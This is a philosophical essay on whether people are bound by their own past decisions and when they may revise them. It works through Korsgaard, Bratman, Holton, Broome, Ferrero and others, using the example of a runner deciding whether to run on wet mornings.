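Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity*, based on lectures she gave in Cambridge in 1992, includes a comment by G. A. Cohen, *Reason, humanity, and the moral law* (1996). Cohen contrasts Hobbes's argument about repeal with an opposite argument, which he also finds in Hobbes, that a law you made binds you because you willed it and cannot deny its authority without contradicting your own will. Since their conclusions contradict each other, at least one of the arguments must be invalid, but Cohen suspects that there is some truth in each.

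Muñoz takes from Cohen the point that a lawmaker is bound by her law until she repeals it. Korsgaard still has to explain what, if anything, prevents the lawmaker from repealing it.

In *Reply*, Korsgaard (1996) first asks why a will must have a universal law, and her argument against particularistic willing offers an answer to Cohen. If the runner could drop her law whenever an impulse went against it, the law would only be a name for whichever impulse was strongest. She can change her principle, but she counts as having had one only if she needs a reason to change it. She could change it because of ice on the road, for example, but not because of rain she had expected.

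This answer works best against someone who changes her principle at every choice. On Monday she runs, on the principle that mornings are for exercise. On Tuesday she stays in bed, on the principle that wet mornings are for resting, and on Wednesday she adopts another principle. Each principle covers all similar cases while she holds it, so she never wills a purely particular maxim.

Strictly, then, the five steps do not rule her out. They lead to the first of these claims, while Korsgaard needs something closer to the second:

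- ∀c ∃P: for every choice c, there is some universal principle P on which the agent makes it.
- ∃P ∀c: there is some universal principle P on which the agent makes every choice c.

Even if an agent must act on some principle every time it acts, it does not follow that it must always act on the same one, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. Requiring the same principle every time is also too strong, since people reasonably revise their principles. Korsgaard needs to show that an agent's principles must last, or at least change only for reasons.

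Korsgaard can fairly say that a principle dropped after one use only described what the person felt like doing. But constant change may itself follow a principle. Garnett quotes Korsgaard's remark that someone who does whatever she is inclined to do, simply because she is inclined to do it, has adopted a universal principle, that of treating all her inclinations as reasons. By Korsgaard's account, this person may change her plans every wet morning and still have a will. So the argument excludes only someone whose changes follow no principle.

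Suppose the runner keeps her rule for nine years. Then, one wet morning, she drops it because her bed is warm, adopts the rule "run on dry mornings", and keeps that rule for the next nine years. By Korsgaard's standard she revised her principle badly, because she changed it for convenience and learned nothing new from the rain. But she had a principle both before and after the change, so her choices were not a heap of impulses. The argument against particularistic willing therefore does not forbid what she did.

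It does make the excuse "just this once" harder to use. If the runner says it on a wet Tuesday exactly like the others, she is keeping her rule while exempting a case it covers. She must either admit that she is acting against her own principle or give up running on all such mornings. That may get some people out of bed, because losing a third of the year's runs seems more serious than losing one, but it will not motivate someone who is happy to stop running on wet mornings altogether.

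Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* argues that a person has practical reasons to regard whoever will later occupy her body as the same agent. In *Conspiracy Commitment and the Self*, Edward Hinchman (2010) attributes to her the view that forming an intention involves identifying with a principle one expects to keep being guided by. He rejects this view and argues that people can commit themselves to themselves only because they can take up a third perspective, like that of a real or imagined co-conspirator. If Korsgaard is right, a runner cannot sincerely decide on Sunday to run every morning while expecting to give up at the first rain. But if the runner on Tuesday is the same agent, she seems to have as much authority to make rules as she had on Sunday.

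The demand for a reason to repeal is also hard to apply to ordinary policies. In *A Law of One's Own*, Tom O'Shea raises a dilemma for philosophers who think that all practical authority comes from self-legislation. If reasons already determine which law a person should make, making it is redundant, and if they do not, her choice is arbitrary. Korsgaard can say that the moral law limits what people may choose. O'Shea replies that much of life involves commitments that morality neither requires nor forbids, such as studying German, and that on her view little besides consistency governs them. Early-morning running is another such commitment. The runner can drop it consistently, as long as she also drops whatever depended on it.

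### Why be an agent of that kind?

More broadly, Korsgaard tries to derive the authority of rational principles from what it is to act, an approach called constitutivism. She compares acting to building a house. A house is something that keeps out the weather, so a builder whose roof leaks has failed by the standard of what she was trying to make. Likewise, in her view, anyone who acts is trying to make herself an agent, and agents act on principles.

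The comparison also helps Korsgaard answer the objection that nobody could act irrationally if following rational principles were simply part of what acting is. She replies that a house with a leaking roof is a bad house but still a house. Similarly, a person can fall short of the standards of action and still act, up to some limit.

This suggests another criticism of the runner who repeals her rule for convenience, which is that she remains an agent but a less unified one. Garnett objects that the argument against willing case by case doesn't show that unity comes in degrees, because a person either identifies with a principle or does not. That claim needs a separate argument, which he finds only implicitly in the book.

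Korsgaard compares an agent to a state. A country makes a demand of another country when its foreign minister does, but not when a pundit does, because the constitution gives the minister that role. The comparison does not count against an agent's repealing its own policies, since states regularly replace laws, sometimes only for convenience, and remain able to act.

Cohen raises a related doubt about Korsgaard's claim that obligation is always a reaction to a threatened loss of identity. In a passage that Matthew Wang Downing reproduces, Cohen says he could give nothing to distant people who are dying, feel bad about it, and still be himself. He might even think it was typical of him. A runner who stays in bed could also think this was typical of her, without feeling that her identity was in danger.

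In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch objects to the whole strategy. Even if Korsgaard has correctly identified what agency requires, someone could say he is content to be a "shmagent", who does something very like acting but without aiming to meet those requirements. He would need a reason to be an agent instead, and an account of what agents are does not obviously give him one.

Constitutivists reply that nobody can decline to be an agent. Korsgaard writes that "choosing not to act makes not acting a kind of action". The supposed shmagent is asking what he has reason to do, so he is already deliberating as agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game does not by itself give a person a reason to play it well.

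The reply has some force against a person who wants to stop choosing altogether, but much less against the runner. She cannot avoid choosing on some principle, and she does so when she adopts "run on dry mornings" while still in bed. Korsgaard could require more of agents, such as keeping their resolutions unless something new turns up. But people do live without being agents in that demanding sense, so the runner could reasonably ask what she would gain by becoming one.

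## Bratman on plans and self-governing policies

Korsgaard tries to derive commitment from what it is to act. A less ambitious approach starts from the fact that people make plans, and allows that some agents may not. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why anyone decides things in advance. Part of his answer is that people often have too little time to think when they have to act. They also need to coordinate their actions with other people's and with their own later actions.

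### What an intention does

Bratman's example is his own plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he has decided to fly, he stops asking whether to go and has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he rules it out because he has arranged to see an old friend then. That leaves a taxi or a bus, which he compares by speed, convenience and cost.

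Plans work like this only if they are consistent with each other and with the planner's beliefs, and only if he fills in the details before it is too late. If he still intends to fly but never settles on a way of reaching the airport, he is being irrational.

Plans have to resist reconsideration. If a traveler asked himself every hour whether to fly, his spouse could not plan to meet him, and deciding early would have saved him no thought. Donald Davidson compared an intention for the future to an "interim report" on what seems best given what one knows now. On his view, a runner's decision on Sunday to run on Tuesday has little authority by Tuesday, because it reflects only what the runner knew on Sunday. Bratman gives the decision more authority, but he does not count it as an ordinary extra reason to run. He suspects that views on which intentions bind by their very nature face a problem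 he calls bootstrapping, in which people create reasons just by deciding.

### When it pays to leave a question closed

Someone decides to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. At the box office she finds that tickets cost more than she expected, though she can afford them. Whether she should reconsider depends partly on how much time and effort that would take.

Suppose someone has decided to see a play, but would choose a concert if she were deciding from scratch. Let g be what she would gain by switching to the concert, and let c be what she would lose by reconsidering, including time and the arrangements she would have to undo. If g is 8 and c is 5, she should reconsider. If g is 3 and c is 5, reconsidering would leave her 2 worse off, so she should buy the ticket for the play. Bratman thinks that in cases of the second kind, a past decision changes, in a limited way, what it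 is reasonable to do.

So far this could be binding by incentive, since c is a disadvantage like any other. But nobody can work out g and c in the foyer without doing most of the reconsidering. People rely on habits instead, and Bratman judges these habits by their long-run effects. It is easier to arrange lunch with someone who rarely reconsiders whether to come. A writer who knows that she does not abandon books lightly can justify the sacrifices of the early months. Bratman thinks that if such a habit is good enough overall, it is reasonable to act on the intention it has left in place, even on some occasions when reconsidering would have been worthwhile.

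By this standard, the runner may reasonably get up on Tuesday without thinking about whether she should, but a difficulty arises when she does think about it.

### Plan worship

J. J. C. Smart had raised the same difficulty for rule utilitarians, who judge rules by their consequences and acts by the rules. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has the best consequences overall, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would do more good. If only consequences justify the rule, Smart argued, obeying it in this case is "superstitious rule-worship". Similarly, the benefits of planning may justify a habit of not reconsidering decisions. But if the runner can see one morning that she would do better to reconsider, sticking to her decision looks like plan worship.

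Bratman largely accepts this and restricts his theory. Someone must reconsider if it is obvious to her that doing so would be worthwhile and she has no special reason to distrust her own judgment. A runner who is half asleep has such a reason. But if she has been awake since five and has thought it through calmly, this defence of her policy no longer applies, because it covers only idle second thoughts.

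Bratman also conjectures that a programmer building an artificial planning system can install whichever strategy of reconsideration works best in the long run, even one that makes no exception for obvious cases. Smart's problem does not arise for the programmer, because she never has to follow the strategy against her own better judgment. A person reflecting on her own plans has to both justify the strategy and follow it. The benefits of planning may therefore justify building a system to stick to its plans in cases where they would not give a person reason to stick to hers.

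### Policies about what counts as a reason

A policy such as "run every morning" is about what to do. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, explains Bratman's idea of a self-governing policy, which is a policy about how to deliberate. A university department might decide that, when it hires, it will give a lot of weight to an applicant's field, use affirmative action only to break ties, and ignore rank. A runner might decide to give no weight to the warmth of her bed when she considers whether to run.

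Bratman is interested in such policies because of an old puzzle about which of a person's attitudes are truly hers, so that acting on them counts as governing herself. Harry Frankfurt had proposed that a desire is truly hers if she has a second-order desire to act on it. Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are only more desires, so adding them serves "just to increase the number of contenders".

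A review of Bratman's book *Structures of Agency* explains that he answers Watson by drawing on Locke's account of personal identity. For Locke, a person is the same as someone in the past if she remembers that person's experiences as her own, and later philosophers have added other psychological connections, including intentions. When the runner intends on Sunday to run on Tuesday, her intention refers to her own future act, and on Tuesday she acts on it as her own earlier decision. A liking for coffee can last as long without referring to any other time. Self-governing policies, which Millgram calls a "cross-temporal spine", connect a person's decisions across many years, and Bratman thinks this gives them the best claim to speak for her.

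The reviewer doubts that such a policy is always rational. A mother may believe that the welfare of two other children matters more than her own child's, and still have a policy of giving her own child's welfare more weight. Given her belief, it is hard to see how the policy could be rational.

Millgram worries about policies that people adopt because they need some policy and their values don't settle which one. He compares them to a university honour code that requires a professor to treat a student as honest even when she is sure he cheated. She follows the code, but she is pretending. The runner's values may not settle whether to run at six or swim at noon. If she decides that comfort counts for nothing simply because she had to decide something, she may end up pretending too.

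Self-governing policies make cancelling a rule harder in one respect. If the runner's policy also covers whether to keep the policy, she cannot cite the warm bed as her reason for dropping it while she holds it. She can still drop it for no reason, and once she has, she can cite the bed again. Bratman could reply that the policy represented her own standpoint and the impulse to drop it did not. That reply is plausible after nine years of running, but less so on the Tuesday after she adopted the policy, when it connects very little of her life.

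### Acting together with oneself

Bratman came to think that the benefits of planning could not fully explain why someone should keep to a plan on a particular occasion. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he therefore turns to the idea of governing one's own life over time. Someone who does this has to govern herself at each stage, and her decisions at the different stages have to connect as the parts of a plan do. Ulysses at the mast manages himself successfully, but he does not meet the first condition, because he does not govern himself while the sirens are singing.

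Bratman tests the idea on a young man described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man thinks that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. He decides to stay, but later reconsiders and decides to fight. Each time he acts on something he values and does not think is outweighed, so he governs himself at each moment. But he has switched from one decision to the other without connecting them, which Bratman calls shuffling, so he governs himself less over time than if he had stayed.

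One argument for this verdict is that intentions exist to settle questions, and the young man has let a settled question reopen. Bratman concedes that this argument is not conclusive. Intentions may exist to settle questions only while the agent thinks the reasons strongly favour what he decided, and the young man never thought that.

Bratman's preferred argument compares one person at different times with several people acting together. When two people carry a piano upstairs, each intends that they do it through both his own intention and the other's. Each also intends to respond to the other and to keep their detailed plans compatible. Each knows that the other's intention depends on his own, and expects that they will succeed if neither gives up. None of this is hidden from either of them.

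A person might decide in the morning how she will answer questions at an interview that evening, and work out part of her approach. In the morning she intends to act through the intention she will have in the evening. In the evening she intends to carry out the morning's decision, and fills in the rest of the approach to fit. Her earlier and later intentions are connected much as the piano carriers' intentions are. What she does in the evening cannot affect the morning, but Bratman points out that later generations of cathedral builders cannot affect earlier ones either. He disagrees with McClennen's suggestion that the earlier self strikes a bargain with the later one, because the earlier self will not be there to respond if the later one breaks it.

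The comparison gives an attractive picture of a well-ordered life, but it leaves out whether anyone can object when a plan is abandoned, which matters for release. If one carrier walks off halfway up the stairs, the other is left holding a piano and can complain, whereas the woman's morning self is no longer there to object when she abandons her approach in the evening.

### Wanting to govern oneself

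The comparison also does not explain why anyone should care about being connected to herself in this way. Caring about it for its own sake could be a mere taste for mental tidiness. Bratman suggests that planning agents normally care about governing themselves over time as an end, and not only as a means to something else. He infers that they have this end because it would explain how someone can resist temptation and still be governing herself.

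Suppose a woman resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party that evening. She knows that at the party she will think it better to have several, and that she will regret it the next day if she does. When the time comes, she must either act against her judgment at that moment or abandon her earlier plan, and either way she seems to fail to govern herself.

The additional end of governing herself over time can resolve this. As a rough illustration, suppose she rates drinking more 4 points above abstaining. If the end adds 6 points to abstaining, abstaining comes out ahead, and she can keep her resolution without acting against her own standpoint. If it would add only 2, drinking still comes out ahead. Abstaining would then not be self-governance at all, so the end gives it no support.

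This looks much like binding by incentive, and Bratman's end might seem to be the same suspect desire for resoluteness that Holton describes. Bratman has an answer, since people have better grounds for wanting to run their own lives than for wanting never to change their minds. Even so, the woman now abstains because, all things considered, abstaining serves what she cares about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman once held that rationality sometimes requires people to act against their present preferences, but has since suggested that there may instead be rational pressure to change those preferences.

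In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) calls the outcome "a modest plan conservatism". Because the young man has already decided to stay with his mother, his end of governing himself counts in favour of staying. This consideration need not make staying the better option. His options may still be impossible to rank, just as someone who cannot rank a six-day beach holiday against a painting course may be no better able to rank a seven-day holiday against it.

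John Broome's example of Abraham shows that shuffling can also leave an agent worse off. Abraham sets out to sacrifice Isaac, but turns back at the foot of the mountain. If he cannot rank obeying God against saving his son, either choice is defensible. But he has damaged his son's trust for nothing, and would have done better never to set out. The example is awkward support for constancy, since constancy would have required him to kill Isaac. The young man may lose nothing comparable by changing his mind, so in his case the argument has to rest on the value of governing oneself.

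Millgram, reviewing Bratman's collection *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, doubts that many people have self-governance as an end. Readers of romance novels and thrillers seem to long for passions or emergencies to sweep them away. People have children and take jobs under arbitrary employers, which makes their lives harder to plan, and they use their phones to rearrange the day from minute to minute. He suggests that convenience explains how people behave much better than self-governance does.

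Some of this evidence is weak. Millgram himself grants that a desire is different from an end one endorses, and raising a child is among the longest plans most people carry out. His example of a battalion commander is better. The commander carries out other people's orders, and if he plans incoherently, he makes the same mistake as anyone else who does. The explanation should then be the same too, but it can't be that he has failed to govern himself if he never set out to. Bratman says at one point that he is discussing only people who care about self-governance. That restriction avoids the objection, but it also means that a runner who doesn't care about governing herself has no reason of this kind to get up.

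### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) introduced a case in which following one's preferences leads to disaster although the preferences never change. A man wears a device, with settings from 0 to 1,000, that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one, with the money. At setting 1,000 he will have $10 million and be in excruciating pain, and he would rather be at 0 with no money.

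```
0 < 1 < 2 < ... < 999 < 1000 < 0
```

Here "<" means he prefers the setting on the right. Because his ranking is circular, he cannot pick the setting he likes best.

Bratman's solution is for the self-torturer to choose a stopping point and keep to it. To explain why keeping to it would be rational, Bratman uses a no-regret condition, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) divide into two parts: the agent will be glad at the end of the plan if he sticks with his resolution, and he will regret it if he does not. If the self-torturer plans to stop at 25 and then wonders about 26, Bratman thinks he should ask what will happen if he abandons his plan. He can reasonably answer that he will slide all the way to 1,000, since 25 was his best chance of stopping. By the same test, Bratman concludes that it would not be rational to drink Kavka's toxin.

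Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), ask why he should expect that. Suppose he moves to 26 and stops there. He has an extra payment, cannot feel the difference, and has nothing to regret. He knows that the last setting is unacceptable, so if he is rational he has good reason to expect that he will stop before it. Some people may be able to stop only at a point they have planned, but that limitation would not apply to rational agents in general.

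They think the self-torturer needs no resolute plan because avoiding serious pain is a vague project, like writing a book. No single hour of work is necessary for finishing the book, and during many of those hours the writer would rather read the newspaper. But if she read it whenever she preferred to, she would never finish the book. Rationality therefore requires her to work often enough, and permits her to work at a given moment even though reading another article would do no harm. Similarly, the self-torturer has to stop in time, and may stop at any of many acceptable settings.

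This account also gives a sensible answer when the offer comes only once. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine that trustworthy scientists offer Barry $100,000 to take one injection that will make his bad back imperceptibly worse. Surely he may accept. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argue instead that if the self-torturer carefully recorded how painful each setting seemed, he would find small differences between some neighbouring settings, and eventually a step that was not worth the money. But then he would have to refuse that step even as a single offer, which is hard to believe.

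In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's case for revising the theory of rational choice fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. Elson holds that a project cannot justify the revision merely by giving rise to the sorites, the ancient paradox in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. White (2017) thinks that neither appealing to plans nor separating single choices from the whole pattern solves the underlying problem. I still think Tenenbaum and Raffman are right about setting 26, because stopping there leads to no regret.

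Running is also a vague project, because missing one run doesn't affect the runner's health but missing three hundred does. "Every morning" is a sharp line where the project has none, like setting 25. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, she must run often enough. On any particular morning she may run even though she would rather sleep, but she doesn't have to. If she knows she would put off her run every morning without a sharp rule, she has a good reason to keep one. That reason comes from her psychology, though, and a friend with better judgment might not need a rule.

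### Withdrawing a policy without contradiction

Suppose the runner, wide awake this time, again swaps "run every morning" for "run on dry mornings". Her plans are consistent just before the change and just after it. She has given up the end of running in the rain, so she is not refusing the means to an end she still has. She has therefore violated none of the standards that apply to plans at a single moment.

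Hinchman (2017) sees a general problem in the idea that an intention is supposed to make it rational to follow through even if the agent would abandon it on reconsidering, since it seems that the person who has to act should be the one who decides. He criticises Bratman and Holton, and proposes that someone who forms an intention expects a story about herself to sweep her later self along. That may well describe a runner who gets up. If the story doesn't move a runner, her prediction was wrong, but it would take more argument to show that she is irrational.

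The no-regret condition applies to her only if she will regret the change. When a policy has no final date, Bratman has her consider how she will see the change at suitable stages along the way. If she gives up wet mornings and is glad of it at every stage, the condition gives her no reason to keep the old rule.

Bratman can still say that the agent governs herself less over time than she could have. She may have kept a more general plan, such as staying fit, just as a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law keeps the plan of earning a degree. That continuity contributes to her self-governance over time. But if she could also have kept the more specific policy while acting on her own standpoint, she lost some self-governance over time by dropping it.

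How much the loss matters depends on how much she cares about governing herself, and Bratman accepts that other ends can outweigh this one. An agent may decisively reject an earlier plan. She might even try to give up the end of governing herself along with her rule about running in the mornings. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman argues that anyone capable of planning and of governing herself over time is under some rational pressure to have that end, so she may not be able to give it up as freely as the rule. But this pressure does not require her to rank the end above an hour's sleep.

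## Whether a past decision is a reason to act on it

Bratman was wary of treating a decision as an extra reason to act, because people could then create reasons just by deciding. In *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), the philosopher Bruno Verbeek argues that people sometimes do create reasons this way. In his version of the Ulysses story, the Sirens is a bar between the office and Ulysses's home, and Penelope is waiting at home with dinner. Ulysses decides that if his friends call him over, he will wave and walk on. They call, and he does as he decided. This seems rational, but it is hard to say what his decision contributed.

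If Ulysses still prefers to go home when his friends call, his earlier decision to do so is superfluous. If he expects to give in against his better judgment, a decision alone seems too weak to help, since a temptation that can overcome his judgment can presumably overcome his decision too. Verbeek is mainly interested in a third case, in which Ulysses remains rational but comes to prefer the bar. On the orthodox theory of rational choice, he should go in. If it is rational for him to go home instead, that must be because he decided to, even though his decision changed nothing about the bar or his home.

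Scott Shapiro has proposed that a genuine decision removes the other option, so once Ulysses decides against entering the bar, he can no longer enter it. Verbeek replies that genuine decisions would then always prevent weakness of will, and nobody could be at fault for breaking one. He thinks this leaves a dilemma: either people can create reasons just by deciding, or their decisions can't justify what they do later.

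### A drug that doesn't work

*Decisions, Reasons and Rationality* (Cullity 2008) illustrates the bootstrapping objection with a man whose doctor convinces him that a drug will cure him, when in fact it will harm him. Cullity uses "reason" to mean a fact that counts for or against an act, whether or not anyone knows it. The man therefore has no reason to take the drug, though it is rational for him to think he does.

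Suppose a man decides on Sunday to take a drug on Tuesday, and the drug's only effect will be an afternoon of nausea. Suppose also that the nausea is a reason of strength 3 against taking it, and that deciding to take it creates a reason of strength 5 in favour. The balance is 3 against taking the drug before he decides, and 2 in favour afterwards. He decided to take the drug because he falsely believed that he ought to, and his decision made that belief true.

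A defender of such reasons could point out that if the drug were lethal, the reason against taking it would be far stronger than 5. But however weak a reason the decision provides, some drug will be just harmful enough that taking it is a mistake before the decision and correct after it. Cullity adds that the reasons for deciding to take the drug are the same as the reasons for taking it. The man's decision was the wrong response to those reasons, so it is hard to see how it could add to them.

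Decisions can change people's reasons. If I pick the slightly worse toothpaste and notice only when I'm in the queue, it may no longer be worth going back. Here the decision matters only because it put me in the queue. If I choose a holiday in Tasmania over an equally good one in Melbourne, and I will in fact go to Tasmania, I no longer have sufficient reason to go to Melbourne or to take a map of it. The decision has removed a reason without adding one. The runner might say the same about choosing a run at six over an equally good swim at noon, but only if her decision is going to stand, which is in doubt on Tuesday.

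In Verbeek's harder case, a mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane. She decides to flip a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and to Jane on tails. The coin lands tails, and fairness now requires her to give the treat to Jane. John Broome suggested to Verbeek that this is because Peter would have received the treat on heads. Verbeek answers that Peter would have received it only because the mother had decided so. He concludes that people do bootstrap reasons into existence by making decisions, and that this is nothing to worry about.

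Cullity's discussion of group decisions suggests a less dramatic reading. Members of a group may have reason to carry out even a mistaken decision, because fairness requires them to respect the procedure that produced it. The decision matters only together with a further consideration. The mother's decision seems to work in the same way, but the man with the drug and the runner have nobody to be fair to.

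### Excluding reasons instead of outweighing them

Joseph Raz thought that a decision gives the agent an exclusionary reason, which is a reason to disregard certain other reasons, rather than one that competes with them by weight. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, explains that Raz also describes a "protected" reason, which combines a reason for an act with a reason to disregard some of the considerations that bear on it.

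On this view, the man with the drug disregards the nausea on Tuesday rather than weighing 5 against 3. This fits the experience of having decided something, since people who have settled a question don't usually weigh everything again. But by itself it makes the bootstrapping worse. If a decision could exclude every reason against an act, the man would have to ignore the harm even if the drug were lethal. Raz's proposal therefore needs an account of when a decision can justifiably exclude other reasons.

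Broome avoids the problem by denying that decisions create reasons at all. He thinks that a person who has decided to do something is under a requirement either to do it or to give up the intention. If D stands for "he intends to take the drug", T for "he takes it" and O for "he ought to see to it that", the requirement is O(D → T). It does not follow from D that O(T). The man can satisfy the requirement in any of three ways:

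| On Tuesday | Takes the drug | Doesn't take it |
|---|---|---|
| Still intends to | satisfied | violated |
| Has given up the intention | satisfied | satisfied |

Verbeek illustrates the point with someone who aims at world domination and would have to kill 5,000 people to achieve it. This person is inconsistent if he keeps the aim and rejects the means, but he has no reason to kill anybody and ought to give up the aim.

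A requirement of this kind also explains a failure that reasons alone cannot. In another of Cullity's examples, a man decides to go to a concert on Sunday, although he believes he ought to spend the evening preparing for a meeting. He is then too lazy to book a ticket before the concert sells out. He is irrational to decide to go, and irrational again not to book the ticket he needs, even though he never thinks he has sufficient reason to go.

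Broome's account therefore handles the drug case well, but it lets the runner satisfy the requirement by giving up her intention while she lies in bed. Broome says that to repudiate an intention, she "must at least think about it for a moment", so dozing off isn't enough. But this condition is easy to meet, and the man who wrote "cancelled" before picking up his phone would meet it.

Ferrero asks why the runner should need to repudiate her decision at all. If she decides to get up now and stays where she is, she is plainly inconsistent. If she decided two days ago, she has had time to change her mind. Broome's answer is partly causal. Intentions tend to last until people carry them out, and without that tendency nobody could finish anything that takes time. Ferrero objects that a decision would then work like a lit fuse, and the runner would exercise control on Tuesday only if she put it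 out. The decision would bind her by construction, but that would not explain why she ought to get up.

### Relying on an earlier self

Ferrero's own proposal is that a decision lets a person divide the work of deliberating between her earlier and later selves. She thinks the matter through once, and later relies on the result instead of starting again. He accepts Raz's view that a decision excludes other reasons, but thinks it is entitled to do so only under four conditions:

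- When she decided, she had no serious defect of rationality.
- Her conditions for deliberating have not improved since then.
- She decided from the practical standpoint she has when she acts, meaning her basic cares, values and preferences at that time.
- She can reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion again in conditions as good as the original ones.

If the man with the drug has learned nothing since Sunday, he may reasonably take it on Tuesday without reconsidering. But his decision has not strengthened the case for the drug. It only stands in for Sunday's assessment, and he can still be criticised if that assessment was wrong. If he reads on Tuesday morning that the drug is useless, he is better placed to judge than he was on Sunday and should no longer rely on the decision.

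This answers the bootstrapping objection, but it limits how far a decision can bind. Like Bratman's defence of planning, it applies to a runner who is half asleep but not to one who has thought carefully and would now decide differently. Ferrero accepts that an agent who could always deliberate perfectly would not need decisions about the future, since she could work out what to do when the time came.

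Temptation is harder for Ferrero to explain, because it may change the agent's standpoint. Verbeek describes a boy of eleven who finds girls repulsive and foresees that in a few years he won't. He would be silly to bind his sixteen-year-old self to avoid them, since he has no reason to distrust his later judgment. If the runner at six in the morning has come to value comfort more, as the boy will come to value girls, Sunday's decision no longer reflects her standpoint. If she is only having a lapse, it still may. Ferrero presumes that the agent shares a standpoint with herself over time, which favours calling it a lapse. But the runner needs a way to tell a lapse from a change of values, and her decision on Sunday does not provide one.

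Hinchman also thinks that people rely on their earlier selves, but he asks for less evidence. According to *Trust and Will*, a person cannot trust someone she judges untrustworthy, including her own earlier self, but she can trust someone without first judging them trustworthy. The man with the drug may therefore act on Sunday's decision without checking how well he made it, unless he remembers that he had a high fever that day.

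This fits ordinary life better than Ferrero's conditions do, since people rarely check whether their own decisions meet such conditions. Ferrero agrees that trust is involved but thinks Hinchman still has to explain what makes an earlier self trustworthy. In any case, trust can make it rational for the man to take the drug without giving him a reason, in Cullity's sense, to take it. Trust also doesn't prevent an agent from withdrawing her commitment. In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman accepts that the commitment disappears if she actually reconsiders and changes her mind.

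The idea of trust also improves on Bratman's no-regret condition. In *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, Hinchman imagines someone who is about to join a cult that will make him hate his parents. He plans to spend a week with them first to show that he loves them. He can obviously intend to do this even though he expects to regret it for the rest of his life. Hinchman concludes that what matters is whether the person would regret having trusted his intention, from a later point of view that makes sense to him now, rather than whether he expects to feel regret.

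### Refusing to think again

Holton defends the runner who avoids reconsidering because she suspects she would change her mind. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he distinguishes resolutions from other intentions by their purpose, which is partly to defeat desires the agent fears she will have. Someone who intends to eat at one restaurant and then switches because she fancies another is merely fickle, but a runner who resolved to get up despite the warm bed is weak-willed if she stays in it because it is warm.

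In *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, Cohen and Handfield (2010) discuss some conditions Holton lists for reconsidering a resolution. It is rational to tend not to reconsider when faced with the temptations the resolution was meant to overcome, or when one's judgment is worse than it was when one made the resolution. It is rational to tend to reconsider if the original reasons no longer hold, if circumstances differ importantly from what one expected, or if one made an important mistake in reasoning. Keeping a resolution is rational when it comes from a tendency that it is rational to have.

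Suppose the man with the drug knew that it would taste foul and resolved to take it anyway. On Tuesday he may rationally refuse to reconsider because of the taste. He still has no reason to take the drug, and if he learns that the doctor was wrong, he should reconsider. Holton's account therefore explains how a decision can seem to add a reason without adding one.

It is less clear how the runner is supposed to stop herself reconsidering. In a later version of the account, which Liberman (2016) examines in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, a resolution consists of two intentions. The runner intends to run, and she also intends not to let that intention be deflected. The second intention is needed because temptation tends to corrupt people's judgment. Liberman argues that the second intention is as vulnerable as the first. Applied to the runner, her argument goes roughly like this:

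1. At six, it seems to the runner that she has a strong reason to stay in bed.
2. When a rational person seems to have a reason for an end, and there is only one rationally permissible way to achieve it, she will seem to have an equally strong reason to take that way.
3. To stay in bed without being irrational, she has to give up her intention to run, and so also her intention to protect it.
4. It will therefore seem to her that she has an equally strong reason to give up both.

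Liberman proposes replacing the second intention with a desire. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) objects that this won't help either, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that the reasons behind the desire will also be insufficient.

Holton replies to such worries that people have willpower, a skill that takes effort and improves with practice. Liberman's argument describes how things look to someone who follows the reasoning through, and the children in Mischel's experiments who covered their eyes were avoiding that reasoning. Sarah Paul points out that temptation seems to raise the question of whether to keep a resolution by itself, so the runner may not be able to avoid it. This makes resolutions hard to keep, but it does not show that keeping one is a mistake.

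Cohen and Handfield object that Holton's account makes it too easy to be rational. Someone on her way into a clinic for a painful procedure probably judges less well than she did at home, so she has a good tendency not to reconsider. She has also just discovered that she fears pain more than she thought, so she has a good tendency to reconsider. Whichever she does, she acts on a tendency that it is rational to have. Holton admits the tension and says that people have to learn from experience which tendency to favour. Cohen and Handfield reply that if he kept refining the conditions, he would end up asking what would be best on each occasion, and the tendencies would no longer matter. If he doesn't, his account faces the charge of plan worship.

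### Resolve as part of being an agent

Cohen and Handfield instead treat resolve, the capacity to stop deliberating, as a rational capacity in its own right, alongside the capacities to judge what is best and to form an intention accordingly. In a case they take from Frank Jackson, a woman named Rosemary decides to have an abortion although she believes, on religious and moral grounds, that she shouldn't. At the clinic she loses her nerve because she is afraid of pain. She does what she thinks best, but Cohen and Handfield still consider her weak-willed because she changed her mind out of fear, not because of her judgment.

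If they are right about Rosemary, abandoning a decision can be a failing even when the decision was wrong by the agent's own standards. This does not mean she should have gone through with it, because they think she may have been irrational whatever she did.

They hold that resolve is valuable because creatures like us could not be agents without it, and not just because it usually benefits us. Dostoevsky's underground man examines his reasons for acting, then the reasons for those reasons, and never begins or finishes anything. Even if this did him no harm, his reasoning would no longer be connected to what he does.

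Resolve does not require sticking to every decision. Cohen and Handfield use a would-be jogger to distinguish three situations. He may want to put off jogging only because the day he planned to do it has arrived. He may have no particular reason to jog on one day rather than another, and have picked some days so that he wouldn't end up doing nothing. Or he may learn that jogging is much less healthy than he thought. If he changes his mind, he is normally irresolute in the first two situations but not in the third. The runner on a wet Tuesday is in one of the first two, and the man who learns that his drug is useless is in the third.

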